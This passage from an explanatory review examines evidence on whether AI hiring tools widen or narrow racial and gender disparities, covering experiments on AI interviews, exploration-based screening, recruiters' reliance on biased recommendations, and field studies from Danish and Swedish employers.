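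An employer using the AI might still have a legal problem. The shortlist shares imply that the recruiters selected minority applicants at about 0.91 times the rate of White and Asian applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. White and Asian applicants reached the AI's top quarter at 0.80 times the rate of minority applicants, and its top 10% at about 0.66 times the rate. The top 10% included only about 95 people, but a standard test gives a p-value of roughly 0.03, so this would be adverse impact in the strict sense. Depending on the cut-off it chose, an employer who bought the tool to reduce racial disparities could therefore replace a small disparity with a larger one in the opposite direction.

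### Who finishes the interview

Scores matter only for people who complete the assessment, and many don't. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview, 68% attended, though this group had only 94 people. Of those invited to an asynchronous interview, 40% completed it.

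The employer also lost strong applicants. Among those with résumé scores in the top 10%, 92% continued when they only had to click a link, compared with 44% when they had to record an interview. Telling applicants that AI, rather than people, would score their answers had a much smaller effect than the recorded format. It lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

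To find out why, Avery and colleagues showed interview invitations to 606 people who had suitable skills and said they would apply for such jobs. Those who saw the asynchronous invitation thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those who saw the live interview invitation, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair.

Minority applicants were no more likely to drop out than White and Asian applicants, so dropouts didn't cancel out the AI's effect on the racial mix of the shortlist. Still, many qualified people of every race dropped out and were never assessed. Women's completion rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than men's, but the AI's higher scores for women more than made up for the extra dropouts. About 52% of the AI's top quarter were women, compared with 37% of the recruiters' top quarter and 44% of the résumé tool's,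 which drew on everyone who applied.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) found in an earlier pair of experiments that AI assessment could attract female applicants. In the first, the researchers advertised a web design job and told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completed applications by 36%, partly because fewer men finished. In the second, technology workers scored the applications. They scored women lower than men when they could see names, but the gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names or showed the evaluators the AI's scores.

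These experiments tested gender, not race, so they don't show that AI scores would change how evaluators treat Black applicants. The effect on women's willingness to apply may not be reliable, since telling applicants in the 2026 experiment that AI would score them did not detectably change the gender gap in completion.

### AI interviewers with human decisions

AI can also conduct the interview and leave the assessment to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that this increased job offers by 12% among applicants for customer service jobs at call centres in the Philippines. According to the paper's 2025 version, the researchers randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them, and most of those given the choice chose the AI. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview along with the results of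 a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human one. Applicants in the AI group were also more likely to start work and to stay for at least a month, and the 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of those hired. Jabarian and Henkel attribute these results to the AI following the interview guide more consistently than the many human interviewers did. The AI also drew out more information relevant to hiring, and recruiters responded by giving more middling interview scores and fewer low ones.

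The published results don't cover race. Even with US applicants, a 12% average increase wouldn't rule out a new disparity. Suppose two groups of equal size both start with an offer rate of 8.70%. If one group's rate rises to 10.76% and the other's doesn't change, the average is 9.73%, as in the experiment, but the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.81.

AI assessment could be either more or less fair than human recruiters. An AI that asks everyone the same questions leaves less room for an interviewer's prejudice. Among applicants who answered a survey, 3.3% of those in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those with a human interviewer. However, only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and applicants can feel fairly treated without having had an equal chance.

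On the other hand, recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview. A similar shift toward testing could hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in the United States, where Rottman and colleagues cite substantial group differences in cognitive test scores. The language test in the Philippines didn't measure the same thing as those cognitive tests, so this is only a risk to check for. The results also may not apply to well-paid jobs. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

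### Reports that give recruiters new information

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruiters choose better when they can read a report on an AI interview, in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. The report rates each of the applicant's skills and gives an overall score. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and its match score, or to one who also saw the report. A hiring manager gave the selected candidates a final interview without knowing which recruiter had chosen them.

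The hiring manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. That is a large improvement, but it comes from 140 finalists, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job, found a similar difference of 20 points, with weaker statistical support. Only a quarter of those invited to the AI interview in that experiment completed it. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with micro1, which makes the tool.

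Aka and colleagues recorded applicants' gender, age and country but not their race. In the second experiment, they ranked applicants by résumé score and again by AI interview score. The third of applicants who gained most from moving from the résumé ranking to the interview ranking had 2.7 years of experience on average, compared with 5.6 for the third who gained least. Those who gained were also younger and less likely to have a master's degree.

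Direct evidence of skill, such as an interview report, could help Black applicants if employers undervalue their résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger résumé helped applicants with Black names less than those with White names. But a recruiter who discounts a Black applicant's degree might also discount a good interview report. An experiment that recorded race could easily settle this by comparing how much the same report score raised each group's chance of being shortlisted.

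### What job tests did to minority hiring

Employers used computers to score applicants long before language models, and earlier research shows that a racial gap in scores need not become a gap in hiring. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied a national retail chain that replaced informal screening by store managers with a computerised job test. Minority applicants scored significantly lower on the test, but its introduction had no measurable effect on minority hiring. Minority and White workers hired with the test both stayed longer, by similar amounts.

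The likely explanation is that the managers' informal judgements had already put minority applicants at a similar disadvantage. Suppose managers had been hiring 10% of White applicants and 8% of minority applicants. A test that passes the same percentages leaves the gap unchanged, but it can still pick better workers within each group. The test would have reduced minority hiring only if it had been harder on minority applicants than the managers were.

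The effect of AI tools on minority hiring also depends partly on the people or procedure they replace. The retail study covers low-paid shop jobs at one company, where managers still had a say in who was hired. Aka and colleagues cite research finding that when managers overrule such tests, they tend to hire people who leave sooner.

### Learning from past hiring decisions

Many résumé-screening algorithms learn from an employer's records, so if the employer rarely hired Black applicants, the algorithm may learn to reject them. But *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) found that an algorithm trained on past decisions can do better than the people who made them. According to Aka and colleagues, Cowgill's screening algorithm selected better candidates than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with nontraditional backgrounds.

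In Cowgill's explanation, the algorithm learns from recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose recruiters usually reject graduates of little-known colleges but occasionally interview one because they are in a good mood or short of candidates. If those few do well, an algorithm can learn from the records that the usual rule is wrong and apply that lesson to every applicant. If recruiters reject such applicants every time, the records contain no successes to learn from and the bias persists. "Nontraditional" in this study refers to things like education and work history, so the result suggests a way to reduce racial disparities but doesn't show that they shrink.

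Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed an algorithm that doesn't have to wait for recruiters to be inconsistent. A conventional algorithm interviews the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. Theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty:

selection score = predicted chance of success + exploration bonus

The bonus is larger when the employer has seen few similar applicants. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 people with a familiar background and hired 300 of them, a success rate of 30%. It has interviewed only 25 people with an unfamiliar background and hired 6, or 24%. The standard error, a measure of how uncertain each rate is, is about 1.4 percentage points for the familiar group and 8.5 for the unfamiliar one. If the bonus equals one standard error, the selection scores are:

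- Familiar background: 30 + 1.4 = 31.4
- Unfamiliar background: 24 + 8.5 = 32.5

A conventional algorithm would choose the familiar applicant, while the exploring algorithm chooses the unfamiliar one and records the result. If people with that background keep succeeding about 24% of the time, the estimate becomes more certain, the uncertainty bonus falls, and the algorithm soon returns to the familiar group. If they do better than expected, their predicted chance of success rises and they keep getting interviews after the bonus has gone. The employer gives up a few interviews with safer applicants to test its old estimate.

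Li and colleagues simulated an exploring algorithm and a conventional one using records of applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Both chose applicants who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's recruiters chose. The exploring algorithm also chose a more diverse group than the recruiters did, while the conventional one chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Their effects on diversity differed because they were designed to treat uncertainty differently.

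The evidence has the same weakness as Avery and colleagues' career data, because an applicant counted as successful if the company's own interviewers approved of them. It also comes from a simulation, which has to estimate how people would have done in interviews they never had. And the bonus goes to any kind of unfamiliar applicant, so it helps Black applicants only where the employer has seen few people like them. That makes it more promising for management, where Black workers hold few of the jobs, than for healthcare support, where they hold about a quarter.

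## Do people follow biased recommendations or correct them?

People do both, and results differ across experiments on which is more common. In a large US experiment on race, people mostly chose candidates from whichever group a simulated AI favoured. In a German-language experiment, people undid about two-fifths of an algorithm's bias against Turkish applicants. In a third experiment, HR and banking professionals largely ignored the AI, even though following it would have earned them more money.

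Automation bias means following a machine's advice without checking it enough to notice its errors. It would pass any racial bias in a hiring tool on to the shortlist. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which would leave recruiters' own biases in place. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches a stereotype one holds. It would be the worst of the three for Black applicants, because recruiters would accept a tool's bias against them and reject a correction in their favour.

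### Three picks from five résumés

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human review removes racial bias from AI recommendations. They analysed the choices of 528 US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with work histories of about the same quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped hide the experiment's purpose and catch participants who weren't reading. The résumés signalled race through names and memberships, such as a position in a Black Student Union.

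The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs paying about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. Eight were low-status jobs paying about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and home health aide. Each participant screened candidates for only one of these two groups.

Participants completed four scenarios, the first without AI. In the other three, a green tick or red cross showed whether the AI recommended each candidate:

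- **Neutral:** the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- **Severe bias:** the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.
- **Moderate bias:** the AI favoured one group in most scenarios but not all.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so they could make the AI favour either group. They based the moderate bias on new tests of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan audited in 2024. On average, the moderate pro-White recommendations favoured White candidates 74% of the time in high-status jobs and 77% of the time in low-status jobs.

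With three places and four qualified candidates, one group had to get two places and the other group one. The table shows the estimated probability that participants chose mostly White candidates, based on 1,526 scenarios.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
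| Severe bias toward White candidates | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderate bias toward non-White candidates | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Severe bias toward non-White candidates | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With recommendations from a biased AI, their choices shifted strongly toward the group it favoured. The results didn't differ significantly between the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates, although each involved only about a third of the participants.

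These probabilities are easier to compare with other hiring data as selection rates. A mostly White shortlist includes both White candidates and one of the two non-White candidates. If the probability of choosing such a shortlist is 0.90, each White candidate gets an interview about 95% of the time and each non-White candidate about 55% of the time, an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule. Participants in this experiment always had to include at least one non-White candidate, so the ratio could fall further if an employer interviewed only two of the four.

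People followed the AI in both groups of jobs, so its effect on occupational gaps would depend on whom it recommended for each. If it recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status ones, the probability of a mostly White shortlist would be 0.90 for the high-status jobs and 0.14 for the low-status ones. That would steer non-White applicants into badly paid work. The embedding models instead favoured White candidates in both groups, so non-White applicants would lose interviews for both well-paid and badly paid jobs.

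### How much weight people gave the AI

A simple formula makes it easier to compare experiments:

outcome = (1 − *w*) × unaided choice + *w* × recommendation

Here *w* is a reliance weight. It is 0 if people choose as they would have without the AI and 1 if their choices match its recommendations. Rearranging the formula gives:

*w* = (outcome − unaided choice) / (recommendation − unaided choice)

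For high-status jobs with severe bias toward White candidates, the unaided probability was 0.493, the recommendation was 1 and the outcome was 0.904. The weight given to the recommendation, *w*, was therefore (0.904 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or 0.81. It was also 0.81 when the severe bias favoured non-White candidates. In low-status jobs, *w* was 0.74 when severe bias favoured White candidates and 0.67 when it favoured non-White candidates.

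This weight only describes the data. Wilson and colleagues didn't use it; they analysed the choices with a logistic regression. A weight of 0.81 could arise if people copied the AI in 81% of scenarios and decided for themselves in the rest, or if everyone moved most of the way toward its recommendation every time.

For moderate bias, *w* was between 0.83 and 1.06. A weight above 1 would mean that people were more biased than the AI, but they exceeded the AI's bias by only one or two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Participants' choices differed significantly from the AI's recommendations only when the bias was severe. They partly corrected that bias, but there is no clear evidence that they corrected bias of the size found in the embedding models.

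High reliance can also reduce a racial gap. Suppose a recruiter choosing between equally qualified Black and White candidates favours White candidates as much as the employers in Lippens and colleagues' pooled estimate. The recruiter would choose the Black candidate about 40% of the time, while the aligned models that Wang and colleagues tested would do so about 52% of the time. If the recruiter gave one of those models a weight of 0.8, the rate would be almost exactly 50%. With a weight of 0.1, it would be about 42%, so most of the recruiter's bias would remain.

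### What the 90% figure means

In this experiment, participants followed severely biased AI up to 90% of the time. The highest figure for moderate bias was about 77%, in low-status jobs where the AI favoured non-White candidates. The 90% figure is the experiment's best-known result, and it is often misreported. Kitahara and Yamaguchi write that participants followed even moderately biased AI up to 90% of the time. A press release from the University of Washington, where most of the experiment's researchers work, also describes choices as following the AI's picks around 90% of the time.

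Neither description separates following the AI from agreeing with it by chance. A participant who ignored the AI's ticks and crosses would still have chosen mostly White candidates about half the time. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that the AI raised this rate from 49% to 90%.

### Why it was easy to follow the AI

The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without picking a worse candidate. If two candidates look equally good and only one has a green tick, the tick is a reasonable way to choose between them. The experiment therefore shows that people let AI settle close decisions. Because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the experiment didn't test whether people would follow it when its choice was clearly worse.

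Participants also had little chance of spotting the bias, because each person saw severe bias in only one scenario. A fair AI picking two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. Seeing this once is weak evidence of discrimination, which a careful recruiter might reasonably dismiss. The pattern would become obvious only over many vacancies.

Some people follow bad AI advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that incorrect advice harmed decisions in a personnel selection task. One possible reason is anchoring, in which people start from the advice and don't adjust enough.

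Wilson and colleagues' participants were not a sample of recruiters. The largest group, about 39%, reported a small amount of experience hiring or managing people. Hiring experience didn't help predict participants' choices, which is some evidence that experienced people would behave similarly, but managing a few employees is different from screening applicants for a living. The researchers paid participants the same amount regardless of whom they chose. They also told participants they wanted to know which AI tools behaved most like people, which gave participants no particular reason to distrust the AI.

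Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios (15%), probably because some read too quickly. The researchers excluded those scenarios and another 429 affected by an error in how often the AI recommended candidates.

The participants' unbiased choices without AI may not be typical of employers. In correspondence studies, real employers favour applicants with White names, whereas these participants knew they were in a study and saw résumés that often stated race outright. Because they started with almost no racial gap, almost any influence from a biased AI would create one. The same AI could affect an employer differently if its recruiters already discriminated.

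### Taking an implicit association test first

Employers sometimes use an implicit association test in unconscious bias training. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when White faces share a key with words like "capable" than when Black faces do, researchers infer that the person associates White people with high status.

Wilson and colleagues gave this test to some participants before they screened résumés and to others afterwards. Participants who took it first had a 13.0% higher preference for Black candidates and a 12.7% higher preference for Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% lower preference in low-status jobs. All these changes went against stereotypes about race and status.

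The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks from the figures. The order of the tasks significantly changed the difference between choices for high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006). But none of the direct comparisons was significant, including the one for Black candidates in high-status jobs. Taking the test may well have made choices less stereotyped overall, but the results don't reliably show which choices it changed.

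The result also doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased AI. The estimates combine scenarios with and without AI, and the test's effect on stereotyped choices didn't vary significantly with the AI's recommendations (p = 0.62). People's scores on the test didn't significantly predict their choices either. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes, in which case a simpler reminder might work just as well.

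### Professionals who largely ignored the AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found much lower reliance. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from HR and half from banking. It covered discrimination by gender and nationality, not race, so it is only indirect evidence about racial disparities.

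The applicants were real people who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The HR professionals chose whom to "hire" for the adding task, while the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants after seeing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did.

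About a third of the professionals chose without AI, a third used a "generic" AI and a third used a "fair" AI. The generic AI took gender and nationality into account, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair AI used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants also saw how the AI had graded each applicant.

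When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Assuming they would otherwise have chosen each applicant half the time, this implies a reliance weight of about 0.1. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

HR professionals in the experiment would have earned more by following the AI's recommendations. Those with the generic AI hired applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended had solved 64.8. Professionals without AI did no better than random choice. The AI's lead would probably be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers had trained it on this same group.

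Low reliance didn't prevent discrimination. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI didn't reduce nationality bias, and German participants still favoured Germans when they used it.

An AI can reverse a small bias in people's choices even if they give its recommendations little weight. Suppose people choose women 52% of the time on their own, and an AI recommends the man every time. If people give the AI's recommendations a weight of 0.1, the share of women chosen falls to 0.9 × 52%, or about 47%.

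The same formula doesn't explain the fair AI's effect on gender. If the AI recommended men and women equally, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the share of women only from 52% to 51.8%. Perhaps participants became more careful about gender after learning that the AI treated it as irrelevant, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't do the same for nationality. Some of the difference may be due to chance.

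Participants rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair, even though the researchers had explained the difference. How much they said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. An employer therefore can't learn much about reliance by asking its recruiters. It would need to compare their choices with the recommendations, and ideally with choices they made without AI.

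Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Follow-up interviews with 13 of them partly support this. These participants believed they could judge individual cases better than AI and doubted that it could rate job interviews. But choosing almost at random would also produce a weight near zero. Predicting how many sums a stranger can solve is an unusual task for HR staff, so some may have guessed without deliberately rejecting the advice.

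*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, another experiment in Germany, found little sign of automation bias. When the system recommended candidates of a foreign race, participants who saw the recommendations tended to choose fewer of these candidates than participants who didn't. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the reason. If so, an employer can't assume that a tool favouring minority applicants will get more of them hired.

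### Correcting a bias without noticing it

People can reduce a bias without realising that it follows a pattern. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 people, mostly in Germany, to test what they believed was a hiring algorithm. Most had no experience in human resources.

Participants assessed eight male applicants for a job managing AI projects and another eight for a job as a software developer. Each applicant had a photo, a name, an age, a short list of qualifications and a score out of 100, which participants could change with a slider. Two applicants in each group of eight had Turkish names, and each was matched with an equally qualified German applicant. For half the participants, the algorithm gave matched applicants nearly identical scores. For the other half, it scored the Turkish applicants about 10 points lower and never put them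 in its final selection of two.

Only 42% of the people who saw the biased algorithm (54 of 130) said it favoured Germans, but so did 12% of those who saw the unbiased one (15 of 130). Some of the 42% may therefore have been guessing or expressing a general suspicion of algorithms, so the share who detected the bias was probably lower.

People nevertheless changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, and on average the changes helped Turkish applicants. For the first matched pair in the manager round, participants with the biased algorithm raised the Turkish applicant's score by 4.7 points and lowered the German's by 6.4, which narrowed the gap by 11.1 points. Participants with the unbiased algorithm also moved the scores in the Turkish applicant's favour, by 4.5 points. The difference of 6.6 points is a rough estimate, based on the published averages, of how much correction the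 bias prompted.

Across the four pairs, people corrected an average of about 4 of the 10 points. Roughly 6 points remained, equivalent to a reliance weight of about 0.6. The correction ranged from about 2 to 7 points between pairs, so this estimate isn't precise.

The people who changed the scores most weren't more likely to report a bias. They may have compared individual scores with qualifications and adjusted the ones that looked wrong, without noticing that the low scores all belonged to Turkish applicants. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also suggest that some people saw unequal treatment but didn't call it bias.

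Dissatisfaction with the algorithm's final selection was a better sign that a participant had noticed the bias. Among participants who saw the biased algorithm in the manager round, 52% of the dissatisfied ones reported a bias, compared with 23% of the satisfied ones. The bias may have been easier to recognise in a list of two German finalists than in a set of slightly low scores. Some participants may also have been dissatisfied because they had already noticed the bias.

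Correcting scores without noticing the pattern gives an employer only a partial safeguard. A recruiter might fix the most obviously unfair scores but never report the problem, so the vendor would have no reason to change the tool. The bias would continue to affect applicants whose scores nobody checked.

### Do people follow only the advice that fits their stereotypes?

Evidence is mixed on selective adherence, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more when it matches stereotypes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an earlier experiment in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias. Participants were, however, more likely to follow an algorithm's negative judgement when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

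Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found only weak support for the same idea. They compared three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people with the changes participants made in each of the two rounds. Only one of the six relationships was significant. People with warmer feelings toward Turkish people changed the manager scores slightly more.

People with more negative feelings were also less likely to report a bias. However, that analysis included all 260 participants, half of whom had no bias to notice, so the answers might reflect a general readiness to suspect discrimination as much as an ability to detect it.

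Wilson and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of selective adherence, because the AI's bias sometimes matched common stereotypes and sometimes contradicted them. For high-status jobs, the reliance weight was 0.81 whether the AI recommended White or non-White candidates. Under selective adherence, it should have been higher when the AI recommended White candidates. For low-status jobs, the weight was slightly higher for recommendations that contradicted stereotypes when the baseline was the scenarios without AI, but lower when the baseline was the neutral scenarios.

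The roughly 15% of participants who said the AI's recommendations weren't important to them showed the opposite of selective adherence. Severe bias that matched stereotypes changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias that contradicted stereotypes changed them by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar kinds of bias more easily. That is plausible, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group split across several conditions.

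Gaudeul and colleagues also found mixed results. With the generic AI, men shifted toward choosing male candidates more than women did, which suggests that people more readily accept advice that favours their own group. But participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Overall, the experiments give some reason to worry about selective adherence but don't show that it is the usual response to biased advice.

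### Why the experiments disagree

The estimated reliance weights range from about 0.1 to 0.8. Because they come from different tasks, their exact values matter less than how widely they vary.

| Experiment | Participants | What the AI showed | Reliance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | US online recruits | Tick or cross | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | German speakers, mostly without HR experience | Score that people could change | About 0.6 |
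| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Overall grade and a grade for each characteristic | About 0.1 |

The most likely explanation is that participants had different amounts of other information to go on. In the US experiment, the main candidates were nearly tied, so even a little trust in the AI could settle the decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their preferences about all of these before they began. The German speakers who edited scores were in between, since they could compare applicants' qualifications but had to start from the algorithm's score.

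Professional experience may explain some of the difference in reliance, but probably not all of it. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the US experiment. Most of the people who corrected scores for Turkish applicants had no HR background, and they still relied on the algorithm less than the US participants did.

The warning about discrimination can't explain much of the Joint Research Centre's result either. The researchers gave that warning only to people with the generic AI and told the others that their AI was fair, but both groups followed the advice equally rarely. Payment should have encouraged people to follow the AI, since its picks performed better, but participants received no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn this. How the AI showed its advice may also have mattered, but these experiments changed too many other things at once to isolate its effect.

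Real screening resembles the US experiment in some ways. A recruiter with 400 applications will find many hard to tell apart and won't have long to read each one. Recruiters are therefore likely to rely heavily on AI recommendations for applicants near the cut-off, where small biases matter most. They have more reason to trust their own judgement about the few who clearly stand out.

But recruiters also have to work with the people they choose, or answer to a manager who does, so they have more reason to check a tool's advice than someone completing four scenarios online. They also see the same tool's recommendations for months, which gives them more chances to notice a pattern. Records from working recruiters are better evidence of the combined effect of these pressures, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides such evidence on gender from Denmark's largest job portal.

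## What happens when working recruiters use AI recommendations?

Working recruiters often depart from AI recommendations, which can help or hurt disadvantaged applicants. On a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI suggested. At a Swedish food retailer, managers received a balanced list of candidates and dropped many of those with non-European-sounding names.

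Studies of working recruiters provide very little evidence about race. None of the four main studies compares Black and White applicants. The Swedish study measures ethnicity through names, the Danish study measures gender, and the other two measure only how good the hiring decisions were.

### Recruiters on a Danish job portal

Jobindex, the company that runs the portal, also works as a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 20 people who might suit the job. Since 2023, an AI hiring tool has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The tool processes the advert and each CV together and predicts how well they match. It learned from the replies of people whom recruiters had contacted.

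In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. The search results hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender. The researchers compared men and women using a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women selected / share of men selected

Each share is calculated out of everyone of that gender with a CV online that month. A ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate. At a ratio of 0.81, recruiters who contacted 1% of the men would contact 0.81% of the women. Unlike an impact ratio, this ratio always divides by the men's rate, so it rises above 1 when women are contacted at a higher rate than men.

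| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people found by hand afterwards | 0.88 |

For each vacancy, the "top picks" are the highest names on the list, equal in number to the people the recruiter contacted. They show what would have happened if Jobindex had let the AI contact people automatically.

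Recruiters clearly moved the result toward parity. On the 37,070 vacancies where they used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top picks and 0.85 among the people recruiters contacted. Both ratios cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the increase.

These recruiters also relied on the AI much less than participants did in the US laboratory experiment on race. The published ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list. One likely reason is that the recruiters could search the whole database for alternatives.

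### Did seeing the AI's list help?

It is much less certain that the list itself made recruiters fairer. Recruiters who used it reached 0.85 and those who skipped it reached 0.81, but they chose when to use it, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start.

The AI's rankings suggest that the vacancies where recruiters used its list differed from those where they skipped it. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.71 in the first group and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 in the second group. The AI produced these rankings before recruiters chose whether to look at them, so the recruiters can't have caused the difference. This gap of about 0.03 could account for most of the 0.04 gap between the two sets of contacts.

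The paper also misstates the size of that gap. It gives the difference between recruiters with and without the list as 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The paper also gives 0.063 for a second comparison, where it is correct: the difference between 0.876, for people recruiters found by hand after viewing the list, and 0.813. The first 0.063 is therefore probably a copying error. The paper reports the smaller gap as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but statistical significance doesn't solve the problem of recruiters choosing their own vacancies.

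Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the list influenced how recruiters searched afterwards, which would explain the ratio of 0.88. But the list contained proportionally more men, so a simpler explanation may be that recruiters had already contacted the best men on it and had fewer suitable men left to find by hand. That would raise the ratio for the later search even if the list had no effect on how anyone searched.

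It is also unclear how recruiters corrected the AI when they couldn't see gender in the search results. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 both for the candidates they viewed and for those whose CVs they opened, and 0.81 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices. If so, a heavier workload would make recruiters less fair, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

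A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, because the comparison is with all available CVs, not just those of qualified candidates. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated everyone equally.

Kaya and Bogers partly deal with this by comparing people within 87 job categories. Women still had a lower chance of being contacted than men in 74 of them. The ratio of women's chance to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where 64% of the CVs were women's. But it was 1.39 for executive management, a well-paid and mostly male field. These figures combine vacancies with and without the AI's list, so they describe the recruiters' work as a whole rather than the effect of AI.

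Only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio came from differences between recruiters, so a few prejudiced recruiters can't explain the overall gap. Contacting more women also didn't appear to make recruiting less successful, since candidates were slightly more likely to reply positively where the ratio was higher. But Jobindex has no data on who was eventually hired, and the study has none on ethnicity.

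### A fair list and a less diverse workforce

The Swedish study, *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024), comes closest to measuring race. It used employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers, which was moving from traditional to algorithmic hiring. The company wanted a more diverse workforce, but diversity fell. The researchers attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, rather than to bias in the algorithm.

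In the new process, applicants answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements, and the managers received a list of qualified candidates. Most of the jobs were at checkouts or in warehouses.

Moa Bursell says in an interview in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment* that applicants with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as others and made up a proportionate share of the list. Managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them. They invited women in proportion to their share of the list, so the disparity was specific to ethnicity.

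Suppose a list has 70 people with European-sounding names and 30 with non-European-sounding names, matching the applicants. If managers interview 35 of the first group and 9 of the second, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.60. An audit of the algorithm alone would find nothing wrong. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, not taken from the company.)

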